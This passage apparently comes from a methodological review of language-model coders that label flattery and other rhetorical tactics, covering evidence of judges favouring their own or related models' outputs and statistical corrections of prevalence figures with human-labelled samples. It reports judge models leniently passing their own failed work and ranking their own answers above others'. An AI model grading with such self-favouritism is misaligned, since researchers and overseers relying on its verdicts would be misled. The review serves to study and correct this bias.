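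The method depends on the human scores measuring quality. Agreement among the raters was low (average alpha 0.28), so the bias terms probably include some real differences in quality between answers. The regression also assumes that, apart from self-preference, models and people score answers in the same way. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do but writes short ones, its self-preference can disappear from the estimate.

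Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence reflects poor judging rather than favouritism. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may be unable to see that its answer is wrong, and would be equally unable to see it in anyone else's. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If $s_J(x, o, o_R)$ is the probability that judge $J$ prefers answer $o$ to a better reference answer $o_R$, their measure is

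$$T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\big]$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own answer and $o_K$ the replacement. They applied this to four earlier sets of experiments, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference also appeared with the replacement answers, leaving 10.4 percent. In 44 percent of the experiments, the corrected bias was zero or negative.

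The reanalysis included the data from *Beyond the Surface*, where the tiny Qwen model had voted for its own inferior answers 49.8 percent of the time. After the correction, its bias was −0.2 points, as one would expect from a judge that guesses. However, the corrected figures varied widely around the average. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, the figure for Qwen2.5-72B was still 19.3 points, although it had got only 50 of those questions wrong.

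For rhetoric, the corresponding test would compare how often a model misses equally subtle flattery in text from its own family and in text from other sources.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Most studies of self-preference ask a model to choose between two answers, but a model coder usually reads one text and decides whether a label applies. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a very similar task, in which a judge reads one answer and decides whether it meets one criterion. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of writer model $G$'s failures that judge $J$ wrongly excuses. The self-preference ratio is

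$$R_{\text{self}}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G \in S_J} O(J,G)}$$

where $S_J$ is the set of writer models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The coder in the worked example misses 30 percent of its own family's flattery and 15 percent of the competitor's, a ratio of 2. For the family version, the numerator is the average over the judge's relatives, without the judge itself.

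Twelve models judged one another's work. A program could determine whether an answer followed a formatting instruction such as "no commas", or whether code passed a test. For medical conversations, people wrote the criteria, and the reference was a majority vote of five language models. The table gives the ratios for eight of the judges.

| Judge | Formatting, own text | Code tests, own text | Medical, own text | Medical, relatives' text |
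|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own programs failed, about 20 times the average of 1.9 percent for programs from other families. This is partly because strong models make subtler mistakes. When the researchers counted only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio fell to about 5.5. The remaining difference need not be favouritism, because GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when it writes the program and when it checks it.

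The ratios are much lower for the medical criteria, which are closer to rhetoric. GPT-5 excused 8.3 percent of its own failures and 5.4 percent of other families'. After adjusting for its general leniency, it gave itself 4 to 5 extra points out of 100. The Llama judges were stricter with themselves than with others. Comparing judges only with writers of similar quality raises Claude Haiku's ratio from 0.90 to 1.13 and lowers Qwen's from 1.12 to 0.95, but leaves Llama 4 Maverick's at 0.71.

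The reference probably hides some of the bias, because GPT-oss-120B was one of the five judges whose votes determined it. With a reference that excluded the GPT family, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67.

If GPT-5's medical ratio of 1.54 applied to the worked example, the coder would report 26.6 percent for its own family instead of 24.5 percent. Most of the other medical ratios would change the figure by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. These estimates are only rough guides, because the ratios mix criteria for good qualities with criteria for faults, such as being too wordy. A tactic label is a criterion for a fault, and a coder excuses the fault by leaving the label off. Self-preference was slightly stronger on criteria for faults. It was also stronger in conversations that tested communication, although that estimate is very imprecise.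 It showed no clear increase in conversations that tested hedging.

A more accurate judge is not necessarily fairer. When researchers set Claude Sonnet's reasoning effort to low instead of the default, its accuracy on formatting rose from 84 to 92 percent, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. The ratio can rise this way when errors on other models' text fall faster than errors on the judge's own text.

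### Comparing coders on the same text

The most natural test for family preference can give the wrong answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers. They describe the average support that judge family $j$ gives to writer family $c$ as

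$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $a_j$ belongs to the judge, $b_c$ is the quality of the writer family and $\gamma_{jc}$ is anything particular to the pairing. One could compare the support a judge gives its own family $f$ with the support it gives the other three, or compare its support for $f$ with what the other three judges give $f$:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}) \qquad P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

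The quality of each family's answers affects the first comparison but not the second. In the first, Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. In the second, judges from every family favoured their own family's answers: Gemma by 8.4 percentage points, Yi and Qwen by 7.6, and Llama by 3.4. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not weaken this effect. The judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 55 percent of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The researchers scored those pairs as ties, so the figures may understate the preference.

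In Awuni and colleagues' design, a judge must divide its support between two answers, so it can't be generous to everyone. A coder of rhetoric can, by applying few labels to anybody. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, show how much this matters. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. If $\rho_k$ is the place that judge $k$ gives to model $m$'s answer, with 1 the best, the model's rank bias on that question compares the average of the seven other judges with its own verdict:

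$$\text{rank bias} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq m}\rho_k - \rho_m$$

A positive value means the model ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other judges did. The table also shows how its 0-to-5 score for that answer differed from theirs.

| Judge | Rank bias, in places | Score bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 |
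| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked themselves higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Terra did so even though it gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, presumably because it scores every model severely. Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. A strict coder can report more flattery in its own family's text than other coders do and still be more lenient toward that text than toward text from other families.

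Ranks can make a slight preference look large. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so a judge with only a very slight preference for its own answer could move it up a place or more. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows how the judges differ but not which of them is right.

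Hiding the authors' names did not prevent the bias. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with every answer's author named, and the bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

### Dark patterns in the coders' own families

Kran and colleagues' check for family preference avoids both problems. They asked how differently each coder treated its own family and the other chatbots, and compared that difference with the one the other two coders found. If $q_{j,\text{own}}$ is the share of coder $j$'s own family's conversations that it labels, and $q_{j,\text{rest}}$ the share for all other chatbots, the comparison amounts to

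$$D_j = (q_{j,\text{own}} - q_{j,\text{rest}}) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \neq j}(q_{k,\text{own}} - q_{k,\text{rest}})$$

where "own" always refers to coder $j$'s family. A negative value suggests leniency. Neither a coder's general strictness nor a family's real behaviour affects the result, as long as they simply add together.

The coders mostly agreed on how the families compared. For example, the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no wider when Claude was the coder than when GPT-4o was, although a preference by Claude for its own family would have widened it. Kran and colleagues give the ratings for brand bias as an example of possible coder bias, because Gemini rated its own family's answers as less deceptive there than GPT-4o and Claude did.

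Brand bias might be the exception because a coder that has learned to describe Google's products favourably could treat praise for them as plain fact. But all three coders agreed poorly with people on brand bias, so GPT-4o and Claude may instead have overcounted it in Gemini's answers. The difference could also be due to chance, since three coders and six patterns gave 18 opportunities for one to stand out.

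*DarkBench* is the only one of these studies in which models labelled misleading tactics. The others measured correctness, quality or preference, so their results may not apply to labelling misleading tactics. The company-by-company check in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* adds little evidence, because the annotators could see the verdicts they were checking.

Jones and colleagues' comparison of AI and human advisers is also open to this bias, because GPT-5.5 coded text from both people and models in its own family. Family preference is unlikely to explain the largest differences, such as the gap in false statements between people (35 percent) and GPT-5 (4.8 percent) when they argued for the right answer. If the true rates were equal and GPT-5.5 caught every human case, it would have had to miss about six in seven of GPT-5's cases. Family preference could much more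 easily explain a gap of a few percentage points.

A direct test would need human labels for each family's text. Researchers would need roughly 120 texts containing the tactic from each family to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.70. If 30 percent of texts contain the tactic, they would have to label about 400 texts per family.

### Why a model might favour its relatives

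Self-recognition is the most obvious explanation. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the judges whether they had written each answer. On the code tests, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a model recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. On the medical criteria, the figures were 1.01 and 0.78. But a model may also be more likely to identify a program as its own because it judges the program correct. Self-recognition also can't explain the preferences that Awuni and colleagues found among judges that were never given their own answers.

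Familiarity is a better-supported explanation for self-preference. Text is familiar to a model if the model can predict its words well, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts them. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave each token (a word or piece of a word) in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 percent. Familiarity may still not cause the preference, because the same training could make a text both easy to predict and attractive to the judge. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the answers with the lowest perplexity, self-preference disappeared on formatting and nearly disappeared on the medical criteria, but the self-preference ratio for code tests was still 1.48.

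Shared style seems to contribute too. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model and may also have corrected weaknesses in the answers, although a check found little change in meaning. Awuni and colleagues found no link between overall stylistic similarity and family preference, but their measure did not isolate features such as lists or hedging. Rewriting is not a remedy for coders of rhetoric, because it would change the flattery and qualifiers they are supposed to label.

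Models may also favour output from related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their own and one another's image captions. All 12 favoured their own, and some related models favoured one another, which the researchers tentatively attribute to reused components and overlapping training data. Because their method rescales the scores so that those for each model's captions vary equally, it shows which models favour which, but not by how many points.

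When models code rhetorical tactics, errors shared within a family may matter more than a preference for the family's own text. If a company's training data presents "What a thoughtful question!" as ordinary politeness, its chatbot will write the phrase often and its coder will leave it unlabelled. The coder would also miss the phrase in a competitor's text, but it would appear there less often. This would produce differential error even if the coder had no preference for its own family. None of these studies tested this explanation, but if it is correct, the remedy would be a clearer codebook.

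### Leaving relatives out, or outvoting them

Excluding coders from the writer's family removes the most obvious source of bias, but it can introduce another, because each family's text is then labelled by different coders. In *DarkBench*, the three coders' average rates were 32 percent for Claude, 43 for Gemini and 48 for GPT-4o. If each company's chatbots were coded only by the other two companies' models, and all the chatbots behaved alike, Anthropic's would average 45.5 percent and OpenAI's 37.5. It is safer to have the same coders label everything and to choose them from families that wrote none of the text.

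A panel of judges from different model families can reduce favouritism towards a judge's own family. Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five families by majority vote. On code tests, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. The reductions on formatting were too small to be statistically clear. Four of the five judges were unrelated to GPT-5, so the remaining ratio probably has more to do with how hard GPT-5's mistakes are to spot than with favouritism.

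Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5 percent of outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel of judges from four model families with a panel in which only one judge was related to one of the writers. Not all of those changes reflect family preference, because the judges also differed in skill and in how strongly they favoured whichever answer came first.

When coders must agree unanimously to flag an answer, as in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, one lenient coder from the chatbot's own model family can prevent the flag. The next table extends the worked example to three coders from different companies, with the same error rates and independent errors. It compares two chatbots, one from the same family as one of the coders and one unrelated to all three. Both flatter in 30 percent of answers.

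| Votes needed for a label | Chatbot with a relative on the panel | Chatbot without one |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 39.8% | 39.9% |
| Two of three | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| All three | 15.2% | 18.4% |

The gap shrinks from 4.5 points to about one under a majority rule but stays above three under a unanimous rule, which also makes both of the figures being compared far too low. Pombal and colleagues tested only majority votes, so the unanimous result is predicted from the arithmetic, not measured. The gap matters less for Salvi and colleagues' main comparison, between sponsored and unsponsored books, because the same chat models described both kinds.

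Coders often make the same mistakes, although the calculation assumes they make different ones. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every writer model had failed, where any agreement among judges beyond chance must come from shared errors. Alpha was 0.31 for formatting and 0.15 for code tests, even though each of the five judges came from a different family.

Voting cannot remove an error that most of the panel shares. Suppose two competing chatbots both flatter at a rate of 30 percent, and every coder misses the same 15 percent of one chatbot's flattery, perhaps because its phrasing sounds like ordinary courtesy. If the coders make no other mistakes, they will report 25.5 percent for that chatbot and 30 percent for its competitor. The 4.5-point gap is as large as with the single biased coder, and adding more coders who miss the same flattery would not reduce it. The coders would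 also agree perfectly, so measuring their agreement would not reveal the error.

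## Correcting prevalence figures with a human-coded sample

People who read a random sample of the texts can find flattery that every model in a panel misses. Researchers can use their labels to measure how good the automated coder is and to correct the prevalence figure for the whole collection without finding and fixing each mistake.

Suppose a model coder labels 10,000 chatbot answers and finds flattery in 14.0 percent of them. People and the model then both label another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same source. People find flattery in 26 of the 500. The model labels 72 as flattery, including 23 of those 26. (Drawing the 500 from within the 10,000 would change the calculations below only slightly.)

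### Two ways to correct the figure

The older correction comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests. It runs the prevalence equation backwards. Grouping the terms that contain the true prevalence $p$ gives

$$q = (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,p + (1-\text{Sp})$$

and solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

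The researcher subtracts the false positive rate from the automated coder's prevalence figure and divides the result by Youden's J. In the sample, sensitivity is 23/26, or 0.885, and specificity is 425/474, or 0.897. The corrected prevalence is 4.7 percent.

The difference estimator doesn't need the error rates. People found flattery in 5.2 percent of the sample and the model in 14.4 percent, so the model overcounted by 9.2 percentage points. Subtracting that from 14.0 leaves 4.8 percent. If $h$ is the people's rate in the sample and $q_s$ the model's rate in the same sample, the estimator is

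$$\hat{p} = q + (h - q_s)$$

Rogan–Gladen requires the coder's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the sample as in the collection, but the tactic may be more common in one than in the other. The difference estimator also requires the tactic to be equally common in both. Lee and colleagues simulated samples in which the true rate ranged from 25 to 75 percent while the collection's rate stayed at 50 percent, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. In a similar test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below one percentage point, while the paper's own calibration method was off by 14 points at the extremes. Researchers who use Rogan–Gladen can therefore add extra examples of a rare tactic to the sample, as long as they don't use the model's labels to choose them. Picking texts that the model has flagged would inflate its measured sensitivity.

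The Rogan–Gladen formula can also return a negative prevalence, as it would if the coder in the example had labelled only 9 percent of the collection, less than its false positive rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that check AI agents handling transactions, one judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a prevalence from that. For a judge that flags 10 percent of cases but misses most defects, the paper puts the true rate between 29 and 56 percent, but only as a rough illustration, because sensitivity was measured per type of defect and prevalence per turn of conversation. A similar mismatch would arise if researchers measured a rhetoric coder's error rates on sentences and then used them to correct a prevalence figure for whole answers.

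### When a correction adds more noise than it removes

A corrected figure has its own sampling error, because another 500 answers would have given a slightly different correction. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth for this reason. For $n$ human labels alone, and for the difference estimator with $N$ further texts that only the model has labelled, the standard errors are

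$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{e-(q-p)^2}{n}}$$

where $e$ is the share of texts that the model mislabels. The second formula is a rearrangement of one in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, who also derive the formulas behind the other two rows of the table below. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 10,000 model-coded texts and 500 human labels.

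| Estimate | 5% tactic, Se = Sp = 0.90 | 30% tactic, Se = 0.95, Sp = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.97 | 2.05 |
| Difference estimator | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.73 | 0.84 |
| Weighted estimator | 0.85 | 0.78 |

For the 5 percent tactic, the difference estimator with 500 human labels is only as precise as about 240 human labels used without the model. The model mislabels 10 percent of texts, so its errors are twice as common as the tactic, and correcting for them requires estimating them from the human-coded sample. For the 30 percent tactic, the model mislabels just 2.2 percent of texts. With so few errors to estimate, the same 500 labels give the precision of about 3,250 used without the model.

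None of this justifies publishing the uncorrected figure of 14 percent, which is nine percentage points too high. That error is more than six times the standard error of the difference estimator.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction outperforms using human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of model-coded texts. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, it does so only when prevalence is between about 17 and 83 percent. For a tactic that appears in 5 percent of texts, both rates would have to be about 0.96. If both are below about 0.85, the correction doesn't outperform human labels at any prevalence. Lee and colleagues also tested seven models at judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

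### Giving the model's labels less weight

A researcher does not have to choose between trusting the model's labels fully and ignoring them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) set out a general framework for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions from any machine-learning system, and for a prevalence figure it amounts to the difference estimator. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the predictions count. For prevalence, the weighted estimator is

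$$\hat{p}_\lambda = h + \lambda\,(q - q_s)$$

This estimator starts from the human coders' rate in the sample and adds a weighted adjustment, the model's rate in the collection minus its rate in the sample. In the example, the model labelled 14.4 percent of the sample as flattery but 14.0 percent of the collection, so the sample probably contains a slightly higher share of flattery than the collection, and the human coders' 5.2 percent should be lowered a little. A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The model's rate should on average be the same in a random sample as in the collection, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased model, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also notes.

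The weight that gives the smallest standard error is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)}{q(1-q)\,(1+n/N)}$$

For the 30 percent tactic the weight is 0.91, so the accurate coder's labels count almost fully. For the 5 percent tactic the weight is 0.30, and the standard error is 0.85 points, compared with 0.97 for the human labels alone. The example's estimate becomes 5.2 + 0.30 × (14.0 − 14.4), or 5.1 percent. The improvement with this coder is modest, equivalent to having about 660 human labels instead of 500. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, no standard method using the same data can do better once the samples are large.

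With small samples, the weight is uncertain because researchers estimate it from the same human labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weighted estimator improves on human labels alone only if the model's labels correlate strongly enough with people's. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.21 for 25 human labels and 0.04 for 500. These thresholds are only rough guides for yes-or-no labels, which aren't normally distributed, but the correlation of about 0.50 in the 5 percent case is well above the threshold for 500 labels.

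Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on real data, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Each comparison had 41 to 49 human labels, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90 percent intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with the weighted estimator. An ordinary interval from the human labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide, so with coders this weak, even the best correction did not improve precision.

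Researchers can also use these formulas to decide how many human labels to collect. Estimating the prevalence of the 30 percent tactic to within two points takes about 2,000 human labels if used alone, or about 260 if combined with the accurate coder's labels. Estimating the 5 percent tactic to within one point takes about 1,800 human labels alone, and still about 1,400 with the weaker coder. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers software for these calculations and warns that researchers who treat predictions as true labels will collect too few human ones.

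### Choosing which texts people read

A simple random sample spends most of its labels on texts that tell the researcher little. For a tactic as rare as flattery in the example, nearly all the answers that the model left unlabelled really are free of it. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method called design-based supervised learning that lets researchers sample some kinds of text more heavily. It requires every text to have a known chance of selection that is greater than zero. If $\pi_i$ is that chance for text $i$, $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label based on the model's label and anything else known about the text, and $R_i$ is 1 for texts that people labelled and 0 for the rest, each text receives the value

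$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

where $Y_i$ is the human label. The average of these values estimates the prevalence. Suppose an answer has a predicted value of 0.3, a 5 percent chance of selection and a human label of 1. Its value is 0.3 + 20 × 0.7, or 14.3, which is absurd for a single text. But the answer also stands in for 19 similar ones that nobody read, and over the whole collection the errors in the predictions cancel out.

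In the 5 percent case, the model flags about 1,400 of 10,000 answers. If people label 250 of the flagged answers and 250 of the others, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, compared with 0.85 for the best-weighted random sample. But the 250 unflagged answers would include only one or two flattering ones on average, and each would add about 0.34 points to the estimate, so the usual confidence interval formula would be unreliable.

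Egami and colleagues tested their method on prevalence estimates, using the open model Flan-UL2 and 100 human labels for each of 17 tasks. In the misinformation task, the model's labels were 78 percent accurate. Prevalence estimates based on those labels alone were off by 9 percentage points, and their 95 percent intervals contained the true value in fewer than 1 percent of trials. The corrected intervals contained it in 96 percent of trials, and the corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. In a toxicity task where the model was only 57 percent accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points for the corrected estimates and 5.0 for human labels alone.

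*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduced confidence-driven inference, which uses the model's confidence to help choose the texts that people label. For each of its labels, the model outputs a probability that the label is right. A second program learns from the first human labels how well that probability predicts errors, and people then label more of the texts where errors seem likely. The final estimate corrects for this uneven selection and weights the model's labels.

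With GPT-4o and 500 human labels, this method's estimates of how many news articles leaned left or right were as precise as if there had been 30 and 64 percent more human labels, respectively. The difference estimator with a random sample gained 21 and 61 percent, so choosing texts by confidence added little for right-leaning articles. In two regressions about politeness, though, the difference estimator did worse than human labels alone. The weight protects against poor model labels but not against a poor choice of texts. If a model confidently labeled every "good question" as flattery, human coders would be less likely to check those answers. The estimate would still be unbiased, but it could be less precise than one from a simple random sample. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that the method could mislead if the texts change over time or researchers can't get labels for the ones they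 select.

### Twenty-one remedies

After measuring how often model labels led to wrong conclusions, Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent those errors. They selected texts for human labeling at random, by low model confidence, or by predicted error. They then used the human labels alone, substituted them for the model's labels on the same texts, or used them in a statistical correction. For methods that also needed model labels, they chose a model at random, always used GPT-4o, or picked the model that agreed best with the human labels.

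Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a further correction, helped little. Between 30 and 38 percent of comparisons without a real difference still came out as significant, compared with about 10 percent when only 100 human labels were used. In the flattery example, replacing the model's labels on 500 of the 10,000 answers would lower the prevalence figure only from 14 percent to about 13.6, because the model's errors in the other 9,500 would remain.

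Confidence-driven inference cut false positives to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them considerably. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected mixtures did. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because an uncorrected analysis treats thousands of imperfect labels as correct and therefore finds many differences, both real and false. More surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20 percent. The choice of texts made little difference, and picking the best model lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

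These results apply only partly to a single prevalence figure, because Baumann and colleagues tested whether two groups differed significantly, and a prevalence figure involves no such test. A narrow interval around the wrong value is the nearest equivalent of a false positive, and that danger applies in full. The nearest equivalent of a missed effect is a wide interval, which is less of a problem because readers can see it. Comparing two prevalence figures also takes more labels than estimating one. If researchers split 500 human labels between two writer models, the standard error of the difference is about twice that of a single figure based on all 500. In the 5 percent case, they could reliably detect only a gap of at least five or six points.

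The prevalence tests by Egami et al. and Gligorić et al. are therefore better evidence on this question, and in those tests the corrections did at least as well as human labels alone. The finding that human labels alone did best may also be partly due to the data, which excluded texts that human coders disagreed about.

### A separate sample for each writer model

Correcting two writer models' figures with the same error rates can make the comparison between them worse if the coder's error rates differ between the models. In the earlier example, both models flattered in 5 percent of answers, but the coder flagged 14 percent of answers from one and 9.25 percent from the other because its specificity was 0.90 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Correcting both figures with the average specificity of 0.925 gives 7.9 and 2.1 percent, which widens the false gap from 4.75 points to 5.8.

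This happened in Fiedler's comparison of exam answers in biology, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but the raw grades put it about 12 points behind. No correction fully worked with graders this poor. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33 points with one grader and 22 with the other, and the intervals excluded zero. With separate error rates, the intervals were too wide to be useful, running from −64 to +53 points with one grader. The weighted estimator with separate samples correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true difference.

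Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, where the intervals included zero and the models were practically tied, shared error rates still increased the false gap from about 4 points to between 6 and 9.

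Some published corrections assume, without testing, that error rates measured on one kind of item also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and corrected the results with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The model's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94 on a human-labelled sample that included no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper applies the same rates to such pairs and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether they hold. Even for the kinds of pairs it did check, three errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate of about 1 to 9 percent.

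The safest approach is to draw a random sample from each group being compared, as Fang and colleagues also advise for subgroups such as time periods or data sources. A comparison of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and human advisers, like the one by Jones and colleagues, would need three samples.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods estimate the figure that human coders would have reached if they had labelled every text. If the coders find 90 percent of the flattery but also mark 3 percent of harmless answers as flattery, they will report 7.35 percent when the true figure is 5 percent. Even a correct adjustment will then converge on 7.35 percent, and more labels from the same coders will only narrow the interval around it.

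Some disagreements with the reference labels come from ambiguity, not error, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how many. After establishing the reference labels, researchers give the model's instructions to two new people who had no part in creating them. If the model departs from the reference in a share $m$ of texts and the new people in a share $u$, the method attributes

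$$\frac{u}{u+m}\cdot m$$

to ambiguity in the task and the rest to the model. Suppose the model departs from the reference in 10 percent of texts and the new people in 6 percent. Ambiguity then accounts for 3.75 percentage points and the model for 6.25. Improving the prompt could remove much of the second part, but the first part calls for a clearer codebook.

The split relies on a strong assumption. If the new people depart from the reference exactly as often as the model does, the formula attributes half of the model's departures to the model, although the task might have caused all of them. The formula also doesn't account for whether the departures occur on the same texts. Xu and colleagues designed the method for ordered scales, where they separate near misses from larger errors. Yes-or-no labels have no near misses, but they allow a simpler check. If the model and the new people both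 depart from the reference on the same text, they must have given it the same label. Those texts are the first to reread, because either the reference is wrong or the rule is unclear.

Human coders may still disagree after rereading when the tactic is one such as misleading statements, on which Jones and colleagues' two raters often disagreed. A researcher could then correct the model's figure twice, once with each coder's labels, and publish both results.

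### What a prevalence report should disclose

Readers can check a corrected figure only if the report also gives the numbers behind it, including, for each group, the model's raw rate, the human coders' rate in the sample, and all four cells of the table comparing their codes. Fiedler also asks researchers to name the estimator, say whether the groups share error rates, and explain which sources of random variation the confidence interval covers. If J is low or differs between groups, he advises them to weaken the claim rather than search for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

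The report should define the set of texts and the unit of coding, explain how researchers chose the texts that people read, and give each text's chance of selection if these chances differed. It should state whether people saw the model's labels first, how often they disagreed with one another, and whether anyone used the same texts to improve the prompt. Besides a list of every configuration tried, Baumann and colleagues ask for the reasons behind the final choice and recommend releasing both sets of labels with the analysis code. For the flattery example, the central part of such a report could be short:

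> The model coder labelled 14.0 percent of 10,000 answers as flattery. Two people who had not seen its labels found flattery in 26 of another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same source. They disagreed about 14 answers and settled these by discussion. The model labelled 72 of the 500 as flattery, including 23 of the 26. Weighting the model's labels by 0.30, we estimate a prevalence of 5.1 percent (95 percent interval: 3.4 to 6.8). We did not use any of the 500 answers to write the prompt.
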